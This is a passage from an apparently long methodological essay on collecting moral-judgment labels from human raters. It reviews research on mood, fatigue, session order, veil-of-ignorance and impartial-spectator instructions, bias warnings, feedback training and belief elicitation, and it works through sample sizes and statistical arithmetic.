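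These averages are almost certainly too high. Klenk's review covers only factors that researchers had found significant, so it can't show how often mood made no difference, and the results as a whole are lopsided in a way that suggests publication bias. Most of the effects also appeared only in dilemmas where the agent harms someone up close, such as pushing a man off a bridge. One study of 48 people found that disgust made consequentialist verdicts more common (g = 0.63), which is unexpected if disgust makes people condemn harmful acts more. The research on disgust looked about this promising before anyone ran large replications.

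Even if mood does affect moral judgments, a collector still wouldn't know which mood to aim for. Being cheerful doesn't make a rater who would push the man more correct than a sad one who wouldn't. Moods that raters bring with them will differ and partly cancel out. A mood that the session creates is a bigger concern, because every rater shares it. If they all see a harrowing case of child abuse first, any effect it has will influence everyone's rating of the same second case. Shuffling the cases separately for each rater spreads that effect across different cases.

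### Tired raters

The most famous evidence that fatigue changes verdicts comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners' success rate fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. The researchers suggested that as judges tire, they fall back on the easier choice, which is to leave the prisoner where they are.

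Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish with one prison before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed much less often, usually came last. Danziger's team answered that the decline remained after they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) then showed with simulations that part of the decline would appear even without fatigue if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break, because favorable rulings take longer. Fatigue may still have played some part, but the fall from 65 percent to almost nothing doesn't show how large its effect was.

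Tiredness could also make raters careless without changing their moral outlook. In a web survey with randomly ordered blocks of questions, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) found that people answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly. But in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) analyzed nine million labels from crowd workers who repeated the same tasks for weeks or months, and found that the quality of each worker's output barely changed. Those tasks had checkable answers, which moral cases usually lack, and stability over months doesn't rule out a decline late in a long session. Laboratory experiments also provide little evidence of a moral shift. Those that overload, hurry or tire people before sacrificial dilemmas show no statistically significant effect when pooled.

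Careless answers from tired raters can look like a change in moral judgment. Suppose tired raters answer one case in five at random, choosing evenly between "wrong" and "permissible". An act that 80 percent would normally call wrong drops to 74 percent, which a collector might read as growing leniency. But an act that 20 percent would normally call wrong rises to 26 percent, because random answers move both figures toward 50 percent. Real leniency would lower both, so a collector can tell it from carelessness only by checking both kinds of case.

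Habitual clicking is harder to spot. A tired rater who always presses the left button will seem to grow more lenient if "permissible" is on the left. Showing half the raters the buttons in the opposite order cancels this out across the group, and keeping the order fixed for each rater avoids confusing them.

### Setting up the session

The parole dispute is a good argument for random order. If each rater sees the cases in a different random order, and the database records every verdict's position, the time it took and any breaks, a difference between early and late verdicts can't come from a difference between early and late cases. Without random order, no later analysis can fully separate the effect of a verdict's position from differences between the cases.

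Nobody has established a safe session length for moral cases. Half an hour followed by a break is a reasonable starting point, and the collector can check it using the same hidden repeats that measure the noise floor. With 10,000 labels and 5 percent repeats, the collector has 500 repeated cases and can compare how often verdicts change when a case comes back early in a session with how often they change when it comes back late. If about 20 percent of verdicts change, the standard error on the difference between the two rates is at least 3.6 percentage points. A rise from 20 to 30 percent would stand out, but a rise to 25 might not.

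Shorter sessions will help whether late verdicts are only noisier or are biased in one direction, but adding raters will help only with the noise. If the verdicts are biased, the collector should either shorten the sessions or estimate the bias from the randomized order and correct for it. Shorter sessions won't remove all the noise, because Boerstler and colleagues' raters changed their minds about contested kidney pairs in sessions of only 60 choices, which take about ten minutes at around ten seconds each.

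Those raters took longer to answer when they departed from their usual verdict, so discarding all fast answers would throw away many consistent ones. A rater who suddenly starts answering in a fraction of their normal time is a better warning sign.

Mood questionnaires, hand-washing prompts and rules about the rater's surroundings aren't worth the money. Even if Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected estimate of d = 0.11 were right, and one rater in 20 were sitting in a foul-smelling room, the split on a 50–50 case would shift by only about 0.2 percentage points. To detect an effect of 0.11 with 80 percent probability, a collector would need about 1,300 disgusted raters and 1,300 comfortable ones.

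## Asking raters to judge impartially

A 60-year-old rater may side with Ben because he is closer to their age, and shuffling cases or shortening sessions won't change that. A collector can instead ask raters to set their own position aside. One well-studied way to do this is the veil of ignorance, in which raters imagine that they could be any of the people affected and don't know which. This instruction changes verdicts, and in one experiment it closed the gap between older and younger raters. But it also changes verdicts in cases where raters have nothing at stake, and that effect is harder to describe as removing a bias.

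### Three ways to word the request

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own status, race, gender, abilities or education. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* adds that they don't know anyone else's either. Psychologists have shrunk this thought experiment to single cases, and they usually tell people the odds of being each person. For the kidney case, a collector could write:

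- **Veil of ignorance.** "Imagine that you are one of these two patients. You have a 50 percent chance of being Anna and a 50 percent chance of being Ben. Thinking only of yourself, whom do you want the surgeon to choose?" The next screen asks, "Now answer as yourself. Who should get the kidney?"
- **Impartial spectator.** "Imagine that you are watching from outside. You know the facts, you have no connection to either patient, and you care equally about both. Who should get the kidney?"
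- **Ideal observer.** "Imagine someone who knows every relevant fact, can vividly picture life as Anna and life as Ben, favors neither, and judges similar cases alike. Who would this person say should get the kidney?"

The veil leaves the rater's self-interest in place but hides the information they would need to serve it. It also gives them no selfish reason to consider how long a patient has already waited. Suppose a transplant would add 20 years to Anna's life and 12 to Ben's. A rater with an even chance of being either can expect 10 extra years if the surgeon chooses Anna and 6 if the surgeon chooses Ben, so a selfish rater picks Anna. The four years that Ben has already waited don't affect this choice, because they are over whatever the surgeon does. A rater who thinks that waiting creates a claim has to reintroduce that belief on the second screen.

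Asking raters to judge as an impartial spectator removes their personal stake without turning the case into a bet, so they can still consider waiting time and past drinking. The idea comes from Adam Smith, and *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) summarizes his spectator as an informed and disinterested observer. A version based on Firth's ideal-observer theory also asks raters to overcome ignorance, but an instruction can't give them the facts they lack. A rater who wrongly believes that most former drinkers relapse will assume that the observer believes it too.

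### From the footbridge to the self-driving car

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested the veil in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants in the veil group first said what they would selfishly want if they didn't know who in the dilemma they would be, then gave a moral judgment on the ordinary version. In the simplest experiments, the control group saw only the ordinary version. The researchers compared the two groups' moral judgments, which didn't include the selfish answers.

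One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five people on the track. Most people refuse to push. Participants in the veil group imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, which gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living if someone pushed the man and a 1 in 6 chance if nobody did. They were more likely than the control group to approve of pushing. They also gave more consequentialist verdicts in a medical dilemma.

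In the charity experiment, participants chose whether a real $200 donation should go to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or to one that treats people in India. Those in the veil group first imagined having a one in three chance of being an American who benefited and a two in three chance of being an Indian who did. They were more likely to choose the Indian charity, according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020).

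The fourth dilemma concerned a self-driving car that must either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. A participant who imagines having an equal chance of being any of the ten people would have a 9 in 10 chance of living if the car swerves. The veil again made people more favorable to swerving.

Doing the arithmetic or imagining oneself in the accident, rather than impartiality, might have produced these results. To test this, the researchers gave some of the 735 people in one car experiment the reversed odds, a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. These people did the same kind of calculation and imagined the same accident, but the group with an equal chance of being each person gave more consequentialist verdicts afterwards.

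The reversed odds show that arithmetic alone doesn't explain the effect. They are weaker evidence that impartiality caused it, because participants may have wanted their second answer to match their first. Those who had just said they wanted the car to swerve would then tend to approve of swerving, and those who had asked it to protect the passenger would tend to disapprove. Huang's team also ran controls for anchoring, the influence of an earlier answer or number on a later one, and concluded that neither anchoring, probability reasoning nor ordinary perspective-taking could explain the effect. In later work, they say more cautiously that these factors may contribute to it.

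### Older and younger raters in the ventilator dilemma

The strongest evidence that the veil of ignorance can remove self-interest comes from a case where raters' own ages gave them a personal stake. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked Americans about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived moments before a 25-year-old, and staff are already preparing the older patient for the machine. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, and the other will die. Participants read the arguments for "first come, first served" and for saving the most years of life, then said whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

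Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. If the doctor treats the older patient, the participant either lives another 15 years or dies at 25. If the doctor treats the younger one, the participant either dies at 65 or lives another 55 years. The expected gain is 7.5 years from treating the older patient and 27.5 years from treating the younger one.

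In the first experiment, 66 percent of the veil group and 53 percent of the control group accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,256 usable participants, and the figures were 61 and 53 percent. The larger sample let them compare age groups:

| Age of participant | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
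| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Younger participants' answers hardly changed, and the small drop could easily be chance. Older participants' answers shifted by 29 points, and the age gap disappeared. If the veil had simply pushed everyone toward saving more years of life, the youngest group should have shifted that way too, since a third of its control members rejected that choice.

The result for the oldest group comes from only 37 people in the veil condition, so the true share could plausibly be between 46 and 76 percent. Age is also an imperfect sign of self-interest, because older people may care more about respecting a queue for reasons unrelated to their own chances of getting a ventilator. The experiment can't separate that principle from self-protection.

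The number of people who failed to follow the task also matters to a collector. In the larger experiment, 45 percent of the veil group failed at least one comprehension check, compared with 13 percent of the control group, partly because the veil group had two dilemmas to understand and so two checks to pass. When the researchers put the people who failed back in, the overall effect was almost the same, at 61 against 53 percent, but the share for veil participants over 60 fell from 62 to 55 percent.

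Huang and colleagues asked raters whether helping the younger patient was acceptable, not whether it was better. A rater could say yes and still think it equally acceptable to treat whoever came first. The researchers note that asking which option is morally better might have encouraged more consequentialist answers, so their percentages don't apply to a question such as "Who should get the kidney?"

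### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose a general rule instead of judging a case. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in a computer task, with a bonus for every tree. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants decided whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the fields with more trees, or help the players who were worst off. The control group knew which field they had when they chose, while the veil group found out only afterward.

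The experiments had 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely than the comparison group to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. In the two largest studies, the odds of choosing that rule were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil. An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn a 50–50 split into 72–28. A smaller study gave an odds ratio of 9.3, but that estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be below 3.

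The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the other three players were bots, which would be surprising if people were being kind to strangers. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", although participants still saw bar charts of who would get what. The words "most disadvantaged" may have reminded people of fairness, so part of the veil's apparent effect may depend on how the collector describes the options.

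Weidinger and colleagues then checked whether people stood by their choices. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new position and asked which rule the participant would choose for another, hypothetical round. The most informative participants were those who had gained from their rule in the first round and would lose from it in the next. In the second study, 66 percent of these participants in the veil group stuck with helping the worst-off, compared with 30 percent in the control group. In both groups, most of those who had chosen to maximize the harvest switched (only 29 and 33 percent repeated their choice).

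This difference may mean that the veil produces firmer convictions, but some of it would appear even if the veil changed nobody's mind. In the control group, players with a poor field had a selfish reason to help the worst-off, and those who chose the rule for that reason would drop it once they got a rich field. Fewer players behind the veil chose the rule for that reason, because they didn't know whether it would benefit them. The 66 percent does show that many people kept to the rule when it no longer suited them, at least when no money depended on the second answer.

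### Why the veil can favor the total or the worst-off

The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment as Rawls and reached a different conclusion. If a chooser has an equal chance of being any of n people, and option X gives those people benefits u₁ to uₙ, the chooser's expected benefit is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

Behind this veil, a person's expected benefit equals the group's average benefit. Anyone who maximizes their own expected benefit therefore picks the option with the best average, which also has the best total when the number of people is fixed. Rawls's chooser doesn't know the odds and so can't calculate an average. Rawls argued that such a person should choose the option whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin.

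Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, devised a case where the two rules disagree. A self-driving car with one passenger is about to hit three pedestrians, and it can respond in ways that give each person a different chance of survival:

| What the car does | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
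| Saves the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% | 1% |
| Protects the worst-off | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% | 38% |
| Protects the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people should choose the first response, which gives them a 74.5 percent chance of survival. Under maximin, the second response is better because it leaves nobody with less than a 38 percent chance.

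Bruno and colleagues gave the choice to 239 Italians. When no labels showed which chance belonged to whom, 64 percent chose to save the most people and 33 percent chose to protect the worst-off. When the passenger and pedestrians were labeled but the participant's role was still hidden, the figures were 52 and 42 percent. The researchers had predicted the opposite change, because they designed the unlabeled version to resemble Rawls's veil and the labeled one to resemble Harsanyi's. But Rawls's argument depends on people not knowing the probabilities, and both versions gave participants even odds. Everyone also saw the unlabeled version first, so the order may explain part of the change.

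Many participants therefore didn't maximize their own chance of survival. Risk aversion can't easily explain this, because a person either lives or dies, and a 74.5 percent chance of living is better than 52. Participants may have read the even odds as a coin toss between being the passenger and being a pedestrian. Protecting the passenger would then give a 66 percent chance of living, against about 50 for either alternative. A selfish person who saw the labels should have chosen that option, but only 6 percent did.

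The Harsanyi–Rawls contrast doesn't by itself explain why Huang's participants moved toward the best total and Weidinger's toward the worst-off. Weidinger's team assigned the four fields at random, so players who guessed this and wanted the largest average bonus should have told the AI to maximize the harvest, but most players behind the veil didn't. The options participants had explain more of the difference. In Huang's footbridge and car cases, somebody dies whatever participants choose, so neither choice improves the worst outcome. In the ventilator case, the worst outcome is death at 25 under one policy and death at 65 under the other, so maximin also favors the younger patient. Only Weidinger's task let participants protect the worst-off at the expense of the total.

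People's motives probably differed between the studies too. Huang's participants were told to answer selfishly. In Weidinger's first study, by the researchers' measure, whether players mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. Players gave those explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifications rather than causes.

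### Does the instruction supply the verdict?

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that Huang's task steers people toward the consequentialist answer. Participants must respond "from a purely self-interested perspective", and they have a 9 in 10 chance of living if the car swerves. Swerving is both the safer choice for the participant and the one that saves more people, so researchers can't tell whether participants who choose it are concerned for others or for their own safety.

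Huang's team can reply that the veil only stops people from favoring themselves, leaving the consequentialist verdict. The ventilator results fit this reply, because the people whose judgments shifted were those whose age gave them a reason to prefer the other policy. But the footbridge results don't, because someone judging that dilemma is neither on the bridge nor on the track and so has no self-interest to remove. The veil still made people more willing to approve of pushing.

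A defender could say that impartiality requires giving all six lives equal weight, not just ignoring your own interests. People who refuse to push can meet that requirement and still believe that nobody may use a person to stop a trolley. The bet excludes that belief, because a selfish chooser cares about the odds of dying and not about how the death happens. Whether the veil has removed a bias or a moral principle from this verdict depends on whether the manner of killing matters, which is what people disagreed about to begin with.

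For the same reason, it is hard to accept the claim in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman, 2022) that its findings support consequentialist ethics. Arithmetic alone makes the best average outcome the right choice in an equal-chance bet. People endorse this outcome after working through the bet, which shows that the exercise is persuasive, but it would be just as persuasive if consequentialism were false. Consequentialist verdicts aren't a reliable sign of impartiality either. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people more willing to sacrifice one person to save others held no more impartial views on matters such as giving up something of their own to help strangers.

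Martin and colleagues also describe a version of the car dilemma without the features they criticize. Participants had an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so they had the same chance of living whatever the car did, and nobody told them to be selfish. They were still more likely to favor the car that saves more people, and more willing to buy one, than participants who considered the accident only as the passenger. This shows that the veil can shift judgments toward saving more people even when doing so doesn't improve the participant's own odds. But the comparison group had to imagine dying in the car, which may have made them unusually self-protective, so the experiment doesn't show how the veil would compare with no instruction at all.

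The veil does not remove other biases. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that people's biases about uncertain risks also affect what they choose behind the veil. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that philosophers who reason carefully still disagree about how people behind the veil would want health care distributed.

### Veils for language models

A language model has no age, nationality or illness, so asking it to judge from behind a veil of ignorance removes no personal stake. If the instruction makes the model's verdicts more consequentialist, the more likely cause is that the prompt has turned a moral question into a calculation.

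To investigate this, Neuman proposes giving a model the same policy question with no identity, with an assigned identity such as employer or worker, and behind a veil. Further versions would specify equal odds of being each person or odds that follow the size of each group. Neuman also suggests describing invented groups, called Orins, Belans and Taves, only by their numbers, incomes, health and opportunities. If the model's answer changes when familiar labels such as "Black" or "Christian" replace the invented names, it is responding to the labels and not to the facts about who is worse off. The design would also separate Harsanyi's veil from Rawls's more clearly than Bruno's experiment did, because one version states the odds and another leaves them out.

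### When a collector should use the veil

The veil is most useful when raters belong to the groups they are judging and their verdicts differ by group. If raters over 60 favor Ben much more often than raters under 30 do, the collector has a reason to try it. If the groups already agree, the veil is more likely to push raters toward consequentialist verdicts than to remove self-interest. Imagined stakes may also affect verdicts less than one would expect. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier research in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's, but most of them still preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

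Anyone who collects labels using the veil of ignorance should randomly assign raters to it and store their answers to the selfish question separately, because "I would want the surgeon to choose Anna" is a self-interested bet rather than a moral judgment. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 53 to 61 percent, as in the larger ventilator experiment, requires about 600 usable raters in each group. If 45 percent of the veil group fail the comprehension checks, the collector has to recruit nearly 1,100 people for that group.

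The cases should include some where, unlike in the ventilator case, younger raters' self-interest conflicts with the expected benefit. Huang and colleagues mention vaccines, which can do more good for older people because the disease is more dangerous to them. If the veil removes self-interest, younger raters should be the ones who change their judgments in these cases. A few footbridge-style cases, where no rater has a stake, would show how much of the change comes from the bet itself.

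The spectator wording is a sensible alternative for the kidney case because it calls for impartiality without excluding Ben's four years on the list. The collector could give it to a third group to see whether it narrows the age gap as much as the veil does.

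## Warning raters about bias and asking them to consider the opposite

Most raters probably think they are impartial already, so asking for impartiality may change little. A collector can instead name a particular bias, or give raters a way to catch themselves. Suppose raters judge a campaign volunteer who takes down the other party's yard signs at night, and the case names the volunteer's party. Few people would defend the party as a reason for a different verdict, but raters may still go easier on their own side. The collector could use any of four instructions:

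- A general request: "Please be as fair and unbiased as you can."
- A warning about a named bias: "People often excuse things in their own party that they would condemn in the other. Try not to let this affect your answer."
- Training with feedback: after ten practice cases, the rater reads, "You called this wrong five times out of five when Republicans did it, and three times out of five when Democrats did." More practice follows.
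- Considering the opposite: "Would you give the same verdict if the other party's volunteer had done this to your party?"

There is some evidence that the last two work better than asking raters to be fair or explaining bias to them, but almost none of it comes from studies of moral verdicts.

### Would you judge the same if it favored the other side?

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two supposed studies, one suggesting that executions deter crime and one suggesting that they don't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested ways to reduce this kind of bias in two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence on social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers got some participants to consider the opposite,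 either by telling them to or by making the opposite possibility more prominent in the materials, and asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request for fairness did.

The researchers think the question about the opposite worked better because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. The question brings those possibilities to mind, which a request to be fair doesn't do. The comparison also makes it less likely that participants were only trying to please the experimenters. If they had been, the request to be fair should have worked better, because it made the desired behavior more obvious.

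The evidence is thin. Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across both experiments, so each group had at most a few dozen people, enough to reliably detect only large effects. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran an exact replication of the 1979 death-penalty experiment, but that experiment tests for the bias, not the remedy.

The opposite is also harder to define in a moral case. For a study of deterrence, it is the same study with the opposite result, and for the yard signs, the rater can swap the parties. But suppose a protester blocks a road to stop a deportation, and the rater has to imagine one who blocks it to demand more deportations. A rater who thinks the cause affects whether the protest is justified can consistently answer "No, I wouldn't judge the same." If the collector treats that answer as evidence of bias, the collector is imposing the view that only the method of protest matters.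 The question should swap only features that the collector has already decided are irrelevant, and raters should be free to answer no.

### Training with feedback

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed people committing them and suggested remedies, such as looking for other explanations. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbor and faced decisions designed to bring out the same three biases. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been, then practiced. A second experiment used a new video and a new game to teach people about three other biases.

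The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before training, immediately afterwards, and 8 or 12 weeks later. The first session was completed by 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second, and about four in five took the final test. The games reduced bias scores by 46 percent in the first experiment and 32 percent in the second immediately after training, and by 35 and 24 percent at the final test. The videos reduced them by 19 and 26 percent immediately, and by about 20 percent at the final test in both.

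Everyone received some kind of training, so part of the improvement might have come from taking a similar test twice. That can't explain why the games did better than the videos, because both groups took the same tests. Knowledge of the biases doesn't explain it either. Immediately after training in the first experiment, the video group scored 69 out of 100 for recognizing biases and telling them apart, and the game group scored only 59 but gave less biased answers. This is discouraging for one-sentence warnings, which teach raters far less than the video did.

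Morewedge and colleagues didn't test moral verdicts. Their six biases were:

- favoring evidence for what one already thinks
- blaming people's character for what their situation made them do
- thinking oneself less biased than others
- relying too much on the first number or fact one meets
- judging probability by resemblance
- assuming that other people think and feel as oneself does

In most of these tasks, people can learn from feedback that their answer was wrong. In the yard-sign case, a rater can learn from feedback that they treated the parties differently, but not whether they were too harsh on one or too lenient on the other. The researchers also cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in which philosophers trained in logic reversed their preferences between similar moral dilemmas just as other academics did.

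A later field study offers more encouraging evidence that training carries over to new tasks. Sellier et al. (2019) gave business students one of the games before or after an unannounced case in one of their courses. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. MindBlog's *training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019) quotes the finding that, among 290 students in three graduate programs, those who had already trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution. The training schedule determined who trained first, which is weaker than random assignment. The researchers could also identify in advance which answer to the case was better.

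### Reminders and predictions in labeling work

Some researchers have tried similar instructions on crowd workers. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju had workers look for bias in text and compared the workers' labels with the workers' own opinions on the same topics. In a 2019 follow-up, the team found that workers with strong opinions gave biased labels, and *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) notes that this was true even of experienced workers. According to *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), the team reduced the bias by making workers aware of their possible biases and by asking them to think about how other workers might respond.

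That result is the most direct support for reminders, but it doesn't transfer easily to moral labels. A worker's opinion of abortion has no bearing on whether a sentence about abortion is slanted, so a link between workers' opinions and their labels is a sign of bias. But if the question is whether an abortion was wrong, the label is meant to record the worker's opinion of abortion, and a reminder to set that opinion aside would remove the moral judgment.

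In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) took the second idea further by using raters' predictions of other people's answers as the labels. They asked 1,590 Democrats and Republicans to rate, from 0 to 1, how far they agreed that statements on topics such as abortion and gun control were arguments. Raters then gave a range for the other participants' average answer, and the researchers used its midpoint as the prediction. In the larger experiment, raters knew that half of the others were Democrats and half Republicans.

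For statements that favored the Democratic side, the gap between the two parties' median answers was 0.15 when raters gave their own judgment and 0.02 when they predicted other people's. For statements that favored the Republican side, the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Offering some raters a bonus for accurate predictions made no notable difference.

Raters from both parties were predicting the same number, so the gap between their answers should shrink even if nobody became less partisan. A better test is whether the predictions were correct, and for the Democratic statements they were too low. In a smaller experiment, raters predicted each party's answers separately and overestimated how reluctant Republicans would be to call these statements arguments.

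More raters can't remove an error that the predictions share. If predictions miss the true average by b and vary between raters with standard deviation s, the typical error of the average of n predictions is

√(b² + s²/n)

For the Democratic statements in the larger experiment, the predictions had a shared error b of about 0.095 and a spread s of about 0.15. Raters' own judgments varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.28, but their average has no shared error if the raters are a fair sample of both parties. With one rater, the typical error is about 0.17 for a prediction and 0.28 for a judgment. With 50 raters, it is about 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for judgments. Across all four statements used in both experiments, Jakobsen and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate with fewer than 19 raters per statement. When all the raters came from one party, predictions were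 more accurate with up to about 40.

Most datasets have far fewer than 19 raters per item, so the method could be useful to a collector who wants to estimate what a population thinks. But the researchers tested only statements that had already divided the parties in a pilot study, and they asked whether something is an argument, not whether an act is wrong. A predicted moral verdict is also a claim about public opinion, so if most people in a region despise a minority, an unprejudiced rater who predicts their verdicts accurately will supply a prejudiced label. The collector should store predictions separately from raters' own verdicts and disclose any substitution of one for the other.

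### Reflecting on one's own background

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to examine how their own lives shaped their judgments, a procedure the researchers call reflexive annotating. Raters first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hurt them. They then rated the fairness of an advertisement for a secretary and one for beauty products. Finally, they reread both advertisements, highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained which parts of their identity had influenced their judgments.

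Some raters reconsidered, including one who had called the job advertisement "very fair" and then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak the language perfectly. This looks like an improvement, because she noticed a relevant fact she had missed. But the study had no control group, and she might have noticed it just by rereading the text with a highlighter. A fair comparison would have other raters reread and highlight the same text without the questions about identity.

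The exercise also took time and emotional effort. In follow-up interviews with five raters, one described childhood memories as emotional and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Some raters wrote almost nothing, such as the single word "Women", which the researchers interpret as a choice not to put in more effort. The task took 32 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 67. At the study's pay of £9 an hour, the average rater cost £4.80 for two texts, though some of the time went on introductory exercises that raters wouldn't need to repeat. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or contested cases. They also warn that detailed personal answers could make raters identifiable.

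The researchers want the dataset to record how raters' backgrounds influence their verdicts, rather than have raters set those backgrounds aside. A developer can then see why two people disagreed about a text. The exercise can therefore succeed without changing any verdict. It is better suited to reasonable disagreement than to a bias that the raters themselves would reject.

### How the failures would look in the data

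To test an instruction, the collector needs pairs of cases that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) proposes pairs that vary an attribute such as race, with the two versions far apart in the session so that raters don't notice. A rater's bias score is the absolute difference between their two labels. This method avoids direct questions about prejudice, which tempt raters to give respectable answers. But absolute differences also include noise, and they don't show which side the rater favored. To judge an instruction, it is better to keep the sign of each difference and average across raters.

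The table gives invented percentages of raters who say that removing yard signs is wrong. A third version of the case, which names no party, helps to tell the failures apart.

| What happened | Rater's own party did it | Other party did it | No party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| The bias disappeared | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Raters overcorrected | 78% | 64% | 70% |
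| Raters tried to look strict | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Raters thought the warning was about others | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Raters who know about a bias still have to guess how large it is, and if they guess too high, they overcorrect and judge their own party more harshly than the other. Training doesn't always cause overcorrection. PsyPost's *rewiring decision making the promising path to overcoming cognitive bias* points out that the trained business students chose the best solution more often, which they wouldn't have done if they had overcorrected. Moral cases rarely have a known best solution, so the collector has to check whether the gap between ratings of the two parties has reversed.

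Raters who want to look strict are harder to detect, because the gap between the parties disappears just as it would if the instruction had worked. The rise in the last column distinguishes the two cases. A warning can also reveal which verdict the collector wants for each party, and then the last column won't help. The collector can check for this by giving another group the reverse warning, that people sometimes judge their own party too harshly to seem fair. If each group's verdicts shift in the direction its warning suggests, the wording is determining the verdicts. Asking raters to consider the opposite carries less of this risk, because a rater who notices a double standard can fix it by condemning their own side or by forgiving the other.

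The last row looks the same as having no instruction. To find out why the warning failed, the collector can ask raters how biased they are compared with other raters. If most say "less than average" while the gap stays at 20 points, they probably believe the warning applies only to other people. Morewedge and colleagues' first game reduced this blind spot, with an effect of d = 0.98 immediately and 0.89 two months later, while the video's effect was about half as large. Players rated their own bias and then saw their actual results. A collector could likewise ask raters to rate their own bias and then show them the results from their yard-sign verdicts, using enough pairs that a difference isn't just noise.

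If each rater judges one version, the collector needs about 640 raters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a 20-point gap has disappeared. That is about 160 for each party version in both the instructed and the uninstructed group. Detecting that the gap has halved would take a total of about 2,560 raters.

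## Asking raters to think longer or judge again later

Experiments on giving people more time to think have mostly been discouraging. Thinking longer sometimes changes verdicts, but not in a consistent direction, and it has not reduced the order and framing effects that researchers tested. The reason to try it is that careful thought might catch mistakes nobody anticipated, whereas a collector can only warn raters about biases the collector has already identified.

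### Four ways to slow a rater down

For the kidney case, the collector could use any of these procedures:

- **Instruction.** "Before you answer, consider the case for Anna and the case for Ben, including anything that counts against your first impression."
- **Forced delay.** The case appears at once, but the answer buttons stay hidden for 15 to 60 seconds.
- **No time pressure.** The collector removes any countdown and pays by the hour, since a worker who earns a fixed fee per case has a reason to hurry even without a clock.
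- **Second judgment.** The case comes back several days later, and the rater answers again without seeing the first verdict.

A delay doesn't ensure that raters think longer, because they can spend the time in another browser tab. Researchers therefore often combine a delay with an instruction to think carefully, and many check whether raters took longer.

### The claim that deliberation favors the greater good

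Most of the experiments test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which attributes judgments to two kinds of thinking. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, explains it with Greene's comparison to a camera. People have a fast, emotional automatic mode and a slow, deliberate manual mode.

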